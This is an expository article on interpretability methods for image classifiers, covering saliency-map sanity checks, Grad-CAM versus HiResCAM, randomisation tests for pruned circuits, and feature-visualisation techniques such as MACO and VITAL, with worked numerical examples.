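A heatmap that follows the rim of a wheel may not be evidence of a wheel circuit, because the rim is also one of the sharpest outlines in the photograph, and a procedure that only finds outlines would mark it too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map (a heatmap of important image regions) with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no network and no training. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike. The team concluded that people can't tell whether a heatmap depends on the network just by looking at it, and proposed damaging the network and checking whether the heatmap changes.

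### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

In the weight test, a researcher computes a heatmap for an image, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and recomputes the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down, and also one at a time with the others intact. They randomised their largest network, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

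For the label test, the team trained a second network of the same design on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Training continued until the network's answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, which it could achieve only by memorising them. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned about digits, this network's heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The team ran this test only on the two small datasets.

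They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in several ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. The team computed it both with the signs and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch.
- The HOG correlation compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient (the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel) and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, hardly changed when the weights did. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also stayed nearly the same.

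Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. The shape of a bird was still visible after many stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

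Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 was at the top of the plot, with the two guided methods that failed.

A very small network shows how outlines can appear without any learning. Suppose it applies one three-by-three kernel to an image, then ReLU, then sums the outputs. Each pixel feeds nine outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the kernel weights that link it to outputs above zero. In an area of uniform brightness, those nine outputs are all above zero or all at zero, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient varies only near an edge, where some outputs are above zero and others are at zero, whether the weights are random or trained.

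### What a failed test shows about a method

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have determined the result. Everything in an MNIST image except the digit is blank, so even a random network responds mostly to the digit. A good method should also highlight the digit for a trained network, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct. ImageNet photographs might cause the same problem because they often have a single object in the centre.

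They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two small ImageNet photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation passed this test in the examples they show, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

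The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the network's weights, but for ordinary photographs the map can still stay much the same after those weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples. They tested only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, so their results don't affect Grad-CAM's pass.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the tests on three networks that find and label objects in photographs, and found that the result depended more on the network than on the heatmap method. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to something like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the maps inflated SSIM. The sample was only 15 images, but the mechanism behind the EfficientDet-D0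 result is clear.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected instead to using the test to rank methods. They proved that unrelated random noise gets close to the best possible SSIM score, because two noise maps have nothing in common, so a method can improve its score by being noisy. Guided Backpropagation scored badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat the plain gradient when the team blurred the regions each method rated highest and measured the drop in the network's output.

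They also showed that when the top of a network is randomised, the lower layers still produce strong activations in some places and weak ones in others. The strong activations tend to dominate what later layers compute, even with random weights. If one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, then by their formula the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3%. A good heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure after the top layers are randomised.

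Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to changes in the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it responds at all. That seems the right lesson from the dispute. A map that doesn't change on images where it should is no evidence about a circuit, and changing is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

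### Grad-CAM in recent tests

Grad-CAM has held up better than some of its variants. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from copies whose convolutional and dense layers are all random, over 565 ImageNet images. These are the average rank correlations of the absolute values, where zero means no relation:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
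| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | −0.502 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.266 |

LayerCAM is a relative of HiResCAM that uses only positive gradients. The −0.502 for Grad-CAM++ means that the random ResNet-50 tended to give low values where the trained one gave high values, so the maps were still related. The ResNet-50 column also needs some caution because the experiment kept the trained normalisation layers, and hiding parts of the image no longer affected the random network's output.

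Other recent results show that the outcome depends heavily on the measure. Smooth maps without negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically, so they can appear to fail the test even when randomisation changes which patches rank highest. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, but only 10.9% of the top-ranked tenth of patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, which would treat a perfectly inverted map as unchanged.

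Some tests randomise much less of the network. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant-disease classification, randomising the classifier head and the final stage made Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP maps made before and after randomising the last three layers of VGG16. Binder and colleagues' argument predicts some similarity in such a case, but not a perfect match.

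These numbers don't come from a standard procedure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions of the weight test that randomise all the weights, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes the evaluation of CAM methods as fragmented. A method that passes on a convolutional network also can't be assumed to pass on a vision transformer, because transformers have no direct equivalent of a channel's activation map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or related methods on transformers and found that researchers often treated this as a trivial extension, although it requires choices that affect the result.

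Similar heatmaps can come from very different calculations, so they are not enough to show that two circuits work alike. *Playing the Network Backward* compares heatmaps and also measures how far two networks differ in the paths along which a method traces the output back to the pixels. After full randomisation of a vision transformer, one method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, although the paths differed about as much as those of two random networks.

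### Heat at places the network did not use

A heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Grad-CAM passes the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but when applied to a network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built to ignore a strip of the image, it highlighted that strip. This happened because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, which can also hide evidence against the class.

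Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at each of two positions, and the network weights the left position by 3 and the right one by −1. The score is 3 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 8. The gradients are 3 and −1, which average 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a heat of 4, even though the right one lowered the score. HiResCAM doesn't average the gradients, so it gives 12 and −4, which become 12 and 0 after the ReLU.

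In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin used everyday photographs to measure the mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the locations that the network used. For two networks that end in a single dense layer, this distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the object. HiResCAM's distance was 0, as the proof guarantees, because the locations used by such networks are by definition what HiResCAM computes. On a chest scan, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

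People might well prefer the less accurate heatmap. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most kinds of object they judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines. Good overlap with a wheel is therefore a poor reason to trust a heatmap of a wheel circuit, since the circuit may be using the road.

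The averaging fault also affects a random network's map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer, random weights, and no connection to the lower half of its activation maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position, including the disconnected half, is at least a fixed multiple of the norm of the pixel patch there, so this lower bound is higher for brighter patches. In a weight test on a photograph of a bright object against a dark background, some of the agreement between the two maps may therefore come from the object's brightness.

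HiResCAM's guarantee covers only a network's last convolutional layer, and few circuits for inner features meet its conditions. HiResCAM is still a sensible choice for these circuits, but nobody has proved that its maps for them show only the places that matter.

### How precisely a coarse map can point

The smooth edges of a heatmap come from the software that enlarges it. A 14 by 14 map has 196 values, which the software expands to 50,176 to cover a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each original value covers a square 16 pixels wide. About two values span a wheel 30 pixels across, which is far too few to separate the tyre from the hub, even if the colours seem to follow the rim closely.

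The uncertainty is larger than one square because each value depends on a wide receptive field, which is why HiResCAM's blank area extended so far beyond the dead strip.

A heatmap from an earlier layer has more values and smaller receptive fields, but it loses HiResCAM's guarantee. Another option is to change the network itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents a transformer that doesn't mix information between image patches before classification, so the class score is a sum of contributions from separate patches. But the network pools patches in deeper layers to save computation, so each contribution has to be divided equally among the four patches in a block. This approach also requires training a new network, so it can't help with circuits in an existing one.

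Enlarging a heatmap can also make numerical comparisons misleading. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged map have almost the same value, so 50,176 pixels provide no more evidence of agreement than the 196 values they came from. Researchers should compare maps at their original size.

### Randomising the circuit instead of the network

The experiments above randomise whole networks or whole layers. The single-layer version by Adebayo and colleagues and the random choice of ten layers in *Scaling Vision Models* are the closest to a circuit test. The tests below are inferences from these studies, which did not carry them out.

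The most direct version randomises only the circuit's own weights:

1. Run the circuit by itself on a set of images. Save the heatmap and the value of the target feature for each image.
2. Shuffle the trained weights within each of the circuit's kernels, and leave the excluded weights at zero. Shuffling keeps the weights at their original sizes, so the signal is less likely to die out than with arbitrary random numbers.
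3. Compute the heatmaps and feature values again.
4. Repeat with several different shuffles.

If the heatmaps stay the same, they depend on the image or the arrangement of the connections and give no information about what the circuit has learned.

A researcher can also shuffle the circuit's weights while the rest of the network stays intact. The feature's value is essential here. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the heatmaps barely changed, which was correct, because connections that skip the layer kept the class scores much as they were. The possible outcomes are:

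| Target feature | Heatmap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The heatmap depends on these weights |
| Changes | Stays the same | The heatmap misses a change that matters |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Other parts of the network may produce the response |
| Stays the same | Changes | The heatmap reacts to details that do not affect the feature |

Even the first outcome needs a comparison, since any serious damage to the network might change the map. Shuffling the same number of kernels outside the circuit would show whether the circuit's kernels affect the map more than others do.

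Another test keeps the trained weights but replaces the circuit with random ones that have the same number of kernels in each layer. It checks whether the real circuit's heatmaps match the full network's better than the random circuits' do. Hamblin and colleagues used random kernels as a baseline for activations, and this test would extend the idea to heatmaps. The comparison can mislead when circuits are very small. Many of the very small circuits in their study had no unbroken path from the image to the feature, and a random circuit with the same defect would produce a blank heatmap, which is too weak a baseline.

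Such a baseline would have helped with the traffic-sign heatmaps of Hadad and colleagues. Their circuit kept 26 of the network's 48 filters, and a random set of 26 might also produce a heatmap fairly close to the full network's. A researcher could compare the real circuit with 99 random ones and report its rank among the 100.

The label test is harder to apply to circuits. For a circuit that computes a class score, a researcher could train a second network on shuffled labels and extract a circuit for the same class. But an inner feature usually has no counterpart in the second network, because retraining produces different channels.

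All of these comparisons need many images, ideally hundreds, chosen before anyone has seen the heatmaps. Photographs with one central object make any two maps look alike. Comparing the circuit's map for one photograph with the full network's map for another measures this effect. If these mismatched pairs have an average correlation of 0.6, a correlation of 0.7 for the correct pairs is only slightly better than the baseline. Photographs with two objects, like the espresso and the baboon, are a harder test. For a wheel circuit, the second object could be a round clock face, which would also test whether the circuit responds to anything circular.

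## Images optimised to activate a circuit as strongly as possible

A heatmap can only mark places in an existing photograph, and properties such as being round and being made of rubber may occur in the same place. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating an image instead. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the circuit responds strongly. Any pattern that emerges either raised the response or came from a constraint that the researchers put on the adjustments, and it can be hard to tell which.

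### Climbing the gradient

The technique goes by the names activation maximisation and feature visualisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, define its goal as the image x* that gives a chosen activation f its highest value:

x* = argmax_x f(x)

Training a network adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

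1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network, or through the circuit by itself, and read off f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises f, using x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂f/∂x_t. Researchers choose the step size ε by trial and error.
5. If a pixel has left the permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
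6. Repeat until f reaches a threshold or a fixed number of steps has passed.

A "maximal" image is the one that activated the circuit most strongly in a particular search. Another image may activate it more strongly, because the search stops at a local maximum.

The choice of f also matters. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish a channel's value at one position, which they call a neuron, from the whole channel. Optimising a neuron changes only the pixels in its receptive field, while optimising the whole channel favours images that repeat the pattern everywhere. Most of their pictures use the whole channel. For an inner feature, the pre-activation is a better target than the value after ReLU, because if the initial noise image gives a negative pre-activation, the gradient after ReLU is zero and the search can't begin.

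An image can be optimised for a class's score before softmax or its probability after softmax. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other class's score to −3 raises the target's probability to 0.993, although the target's score is still 2. An image optimised for probability may therefore reach a high value because it lacks evidence for other classes. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from optimising the score before softmax, but says that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in softmax, because an image optimised for the hartebeest score is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too, while optimising the probability favours features that distinguish the two antelopes. For a pruned circuit, the score before softmax seems safer, since pruning may have distorted the scores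 of the other classes.

### Two pixels and a lost connection

Take a unit that looks at two pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has the pre-activation 3a − b. The gradient is 3 for a and −1 for b wherever the search starts. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to a and subtracts 0.1 from b:

| Step | a | b | 3a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
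| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The second step would take a to 1.1, so the program sets it back to 1. By the fifth step the image is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, and no permitted image scores higher.

Suppose pruning deletes the negative weight, so the circuit computes 3a. The value of b no longer matters, and every image with a = 1 activates the circuit as strongly as possible. One such image is (1, 1), two white pixels, which produces an activation of 3 in the circuit but only 2 in the full unit.

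But (1, 0) is still maximal too. If the search happens to end there, the circuit's image will be identical to the full unit's, and comparing them won't reveal that the circuit has lost an inhibitory connection. The black pixel appears in the circuit's image by chance, whereas in the full unit's image it appears because white would lower the response.

### Why the raw result looks like noise

The basic search rarely produces a recognisable image on a real network. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, brightly coloured noise. Similarly, when the search starts from a photograph, a few barely visible changes can make a network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

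The number of pixels partly explains this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a tiny change to each value raised the activation by 0.0001, and the effects added up, the total gain would be about 15. The search does not favour a recognisable pepper over thousands of changes that mean nothing to a person but produce the same gain.

*Feature Visualization* also points to strided convolutions and pooling, which create regular patterns in the gradient. For example, a kernel of width three, with every weight equal to 1, might move along a row of pixels two at a time. Neighbouring positions overlap by one pixel, so away from the ends of the row, every other pixel feeds two outputs and the rest feed one. The gradient of the summed outputs is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. Each optimisation step adds faint stripes to the image, although the kernel weights every pixel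 equally. In two dimensions the result is a checkerboard. The paper presents this as an important part of the cause and says that nobody fully understands the rest.

### What each remedy changes

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the target f(x), so that the search maximises f(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. R might grow with extreme pixel values or with total variation, the amount of difference between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at each step has much the same effect as penalising total variation, and both methods suppress real edges as well as noise.

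In the two-pixel example, whether the lost connection is visible depends on the penalty. A mild penalty on bright pixels, 0.1(a² + b²), produces (1, 0) for both the full unit and the circuit, because in the circuit the penalty darkens b in place of the missing weight. A smoothness penalty of (a − b)² produces (1, 1) for the circuit and (1, 0.5) for the full unit, so their pictures differ. However, the full unit's picture then has a grey pixel where the unit would respond most to black.

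Another remedy is to shift, rotate, rescale or crop the image at random before each step. This suppresses fine noise, which depends on exact alignment, but keeps broad shapes. For example, if black and white alternate from pixel to pixel, a one-pixel shift swaps them, and the pattern may no longer activate the circuit. However, the resulting image can't show a circuit's real dependence on alignment. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they fit within the transformer's grid of patches. Random shifts would favour images that activate the feature at any alignment, so the final image would probably not show this limitation.

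The Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that broad ones change faster, and also decorrelates the colour channels, which tend to vary together in photographs. This affects which peak the search is likely to reach but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change which images are maximal. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps strengthening the fine waves.

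These techniques are still used regularly, usually in combination. *SALVE* (2025) uses random transformations and penalties on pixel values and total variation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses rotation, scaling and cropping to avoid the high-frequency artefacts that appear when images are optimised without such constraints. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises in Fourier space and adds a penalty intended to produce dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its images is not evidence that the feature responds more strongly to dark backgrounds.

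### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fourier pictures get worse in deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that images optimised for the classes of a vision transformer had far more energy in fine detail than natural photographs do. Their method, MACO, removes the search's control over this energy. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

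image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. The team let phase vary because people rely on it much more than on magnitude to recognise objects. MACO also needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the older method used about a dozen.

The team used MACO to make 500 class images for each of three networks and compared them with images from the older Fourier method. FID, which measures the distance between generated images and real photographs (lower is better), improved modestly, from 250 to 231 on one transformer and from 318 to 313 on a ResNet. The gains were much larger when the team showed the images to six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, these recognised 48% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images.

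The more natural images activated the class less strongly. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency mask, random crops and noise one after another, the class score rose from 5.1 for standard MACO to 11.7 with all three removed, and the images became less like real photographs.

Fixing the magnitudes can also add content that the unit doesn't respond to. If a unit responds only to fine stripes in one direction, its ideal image contains little else, but a MACO image must include all other waves at the strengths they have in an average photograph. The transparency mask partly compensates by fading regions with small gradients during the search. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs.

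### VITAL: imitating the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs, typically 50, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner channel, they are the cropped patches that activate that channel most.

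The method compares two distributions by sorting the values of each channel. Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 0, 8 and 9 at four positions in the generated image, while the reference photographs typically give 0, 6, 1 and 0. Sorted, these are 0, 8, 9, 9 and 0, 0, 1, 6, and the mean squared difference is (0 + 64 + 64 + 9)/4 = 34.25. The generated image has three strong responses where the photographs have one, so the optimisation reduces the extra ones. This removes the repetition common in older images. But sorting discards position, and the method has trouble with objects whose parts have a complicated spatial arrangement, such as ambulances.

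For inner channels, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an attribution score for how much the activation contributed to the target. Without this step, a picture for a channel that detects birds' beaks might include grass, because grass activates other channels in many photographs of birds.

The table gives the percentage of class pictures classified correctly by the network under study and by CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

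| Network and judge | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, judged by itself | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | – |
| ResNet50, judged by CLIP | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ViT-L-16, judged by itself | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | – |
| ViT-L-16, judged by CLIP | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |

These large gains in recognisability also show how much the scores depend on the set-up. Fel and colleagues had reported that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of their MACO images from a ResNet, although they used a different version of the network and larger images.

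The supplement to *VITAL* compares how strongly synthetic images activate 90 inner channels of ResNet50 with how strongly each channel's 50 most activating photographs do. The chance that a synthetic image activated the channel more strongly than one of these photographs did was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO, though designed to maximise activation, thus usually produced images that activated the channel less than its best photographs did. By contrast, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity, and these activated the model's face region about four times as strongly as a natural photograph of a face did. A reader can't tell from an optimised image whether it activates the circuit more strongly than photographs do,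 so the image should come with its activation and the highest activation found among photographs.

### Does the natural look come from the network?

The most effective way to make the images look natural is to add a second model trained on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels to maximise f(G(h)), so it can only reach images that the generator can produce.

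Older optimised images of a bell pepper often show scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. The network may have learned the overall shape, and the pixel-by-pixel search may have failed to produce it. Or the network may rely on patches of skin and never have learned the shape, in which case the scattered pieces are accurate. A generator trained on photographs will tend to draw a whole pepper in either case.

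Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that simple penalties have the same problem in a milder form. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty acts as an unstated belief about which images are likely. They propose making this belief explicit with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and drawing images from

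q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β f(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image according to the diffusion model and β sets the weight of the activation. For example, suppose β is 1, an ordinary-looking image has an activation of 5, and an odd texture has an activation of 10 but is a thousand times less probable. The ordinary image then comes up about seven times as often, since 1000 · e⁵/e¹⁰ ≈ 6.7. Someone who saw only the samples would probably conclude that the feature detects whatever the ordinary image shows.

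The team tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and tuned all the methods to reach similar activations. Raters found the method's images clearer than MACO's at about the same activation. This is a fairer comparison than one that lets activation fall as the images become more natural. The team acknowledges that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

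VITAL avoids a separate generator, partly because its developers share this worry, but the reference photographs are themselves a prior. For a class picture, the loss doesn't include the class score, and the target enters only through the choice of references. In one experiment, the team contaminated the references with 5, 10 and 20 images from other classes. The share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet50 still classified at least 99.8% of them correctly. The network and the target class were the same throughout, so the change in the pictures came from the references. A good deal of the natural look therefore comes from the prior, and the network's confidence doesn't show how much.

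The problem is worse for circuits. If a researcher picks the references with the full network and matches its activations, the resulting image reflects the full network, regardless of what was pruned. For the image to reflect the circuit, both steps would have to use the circuit alone.

### The feature's picture and the circuit's picture

Hamblin and colleagues made their pictures with Lucent, a standard software library for the Fourier method, at its default settings. The picture from the 13-kernel circuit for conv3:56 is simpler partly because of the pruning, since 13 kernels can only produce fairly simple pictures. Its simplicity therefore doesn't show that the circuit has separated the channel's true function from incidental detail. The correlation with the original activations is better evidence of that.

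The extra detail in the full network's picture presumably comes from some of the 12,851 kernels that the circuit lacks. These kernels make little difference to the ranking of ordinary photographs, but an optimised image can combine patterns that rarely occur together, so a connection that hardly matters for photographs can have a visible effect. The circuit can therefore work well on photographs even if its picture differs from the full network's, and it can be missing a connection even if the two pictures are identical.

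Running each image through both the circuit and the full network gives more information than looking at the pair. Optimising an image for the two-pixel circuit leaves b at its starting value, so starting values of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the maximal images (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The circuit's activation is 3 for all three, while the full unit's is 3, 2.5 and 2. A researcher who tested only the first image would find no difference, but across all three, both the full unit's falling activation and the varying second pixel reveal the lost connection. In a real network, this check requires several random starts and ideally a run with weak penalties, because a strong penalty might fix a pixel like b at the same value every time.

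Görgün and colleagues use their pictures to draw what they call small circuits, each linking a class to the three channels in the penultimate layer most relevant to it. The channels for "zebra" appear to show stripes and fur, and one for "pineapple" appears to show assorted fruit. The team reads the assorted fruit as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show pineapples with other fruit. These diagrams are a good source of hypotheses but, like the diagram of the car circuit, they don't establish that three channels are enough.

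### Splitting a feature that responds to two things

The optimised image of a polysemantic feature may show only one of its meanings. Repeating the search from new noise often doesn't help because, according to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), it usually converges on a similar picture. To get more variety, *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and rewards differences between them. For unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The reward can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

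Hamblin and colleagues went further and separated the computations behind each meaning. To find channels with more than one meaning, they collected the 300 strongest activations of each AlexNet channel and looked at how the layer's other channels responded at the same places. If these responses fell into distinct clusters, the channel was probably reacting to different things. One such channel, conv5:9, responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

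Both responses could still have come from one feature, since terriers and cylinders might share some pattern that people overlook. To test this, the researchers scored the upstream kernels twice, once using only the terrier patches and once using only the metal ones. They used each set of scores to prune the network to a subcircuit, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels. If a shared pattern explained both responses, the terrier subcircuit should have preserved the response to metal too.

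As the researchers removed kernels, each subcircuit lost the other category's activations well before its own. The two subcircuits shared most of their first-layer kernels, which detect simple edges and spots, but differed in later layers. Their optimised images were also clearly different. As a control, the researchers mixed the patches, split them at random into two halves and pruned again. The resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves. The researchers repeated the analysis on a channel that responds to monkeys' faces and written text.

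The responses to the other category and the control are the best evidence here. The pictures alone would be weaker evidence, since a subcircuit selected to preserve responses to terriers might be expected to have a terrier-like picture. They are still useful because they suggest what each subcircuit responds to without relying on the researchers' labels for the photographs. Later methods build on the same idea. *PURE* (2024), for example, uses circuits to turn polysemantic neurons into purer features.

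But separable subcircuits don't prove that a feature is polysemantic. Hamblin and colleagues also studied conv4:53, which seems to detect concentric circles, using drawings of arcs at different sizes and angles. Subcircuits pruned for arcs at two different angles shared fewer than 10% of their kernels, although both arcs are parts of a circle. The channel also gave negative values for right-angled corners, and separate subcircuits caused this inhibition. An image optimised to excite the channel shows circles but not the corners that inhibit it.

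### Optimised images or the best photographs?

An alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the circuit most. They look natural without any prior, and they show that the circuit's preferred pattern occurs in real images. Their weakness, as with the dogs' heads that activate unit 4b:409, is that things in photographs appear alongside other things. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch. An optimised image needs to include the branch only if the branch raises the activation or the prior adds it.

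Photographs can also correct misreadings of optimised images. In *Feature Visualization*, a simple optimised image for one InceptionV1 unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Some images in a more varied optimised set had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

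Cropping a photograph removes some of the other things that appear alongside whatever activates a feature, and it is essential for interpreting some features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that many early features looked meaningless when people saw only the whole photographs that activated them most, but looked consistent once people also saw the individual patches. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features this way, without optimised images.

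Optimised images and top-ranked photographs both usually come from the extreme end of a circuit's range. The nine strongest photographs in a set of 50,000 make up 0.018% of it, and all nine may show the same one of several things the circuit responds to. A wheel circuit might have nine car wheels at the top and respond half as strongly to clocks, plates and manhole covers. Optimising for the strongest activation doesn't reveal these weaker responses. With a dataset, a researcher can look for them by dividing the range of activations into bands and drawing photographs at random from each. The middle bands are especially worth checking for a pruned circuit, because its activations could match the full network's on the top wheel photographs but differ on the clocks.

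## Images that activate a circuit least

Maximal images show what raises a circuit's response but reveal little about what lowers it. The optimised image for conv4:53, for example, shows circles but none of the corners that inhibit the channel. A minimal image is the obvious place to look for them, and *Feature Visualization* mentioned very negative images alongside very positive ones. But researchers can mean different things by "minimal", and ReLU makes the low end of a unit's range harder to interpret than the high end.

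### A zero, a negative value and a blank image

The two-pixel unit that computes 3a − b is enough to separate the meanings.

| Image (a, b) | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

A minimal image could be any image with an output of zero after ReLU. These are the images in which b is at least three times a, and they make up a sixth of all possible two-pixel images. It could also be the image with the lowest pre-activation, which is (0, 1). Or it could be an image in which neither pixel contributes anything to the unit, such as (0, 0). This last meaning depends on what counts as blank, since two grey pixels look as empty as two black ones but give the unit a value of 1.

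In a real network, most of a dataset can tie at zero. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied unit 3b:379 of InceptionV1, which responds to curves at a particular angle, in *Curve Detectors*. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Ranking 50,000 image crops by the value after ReLU would therefore leave roughly 44,500 tied for last place, and any nine "minimal" crops picked from them would be arbitrary.

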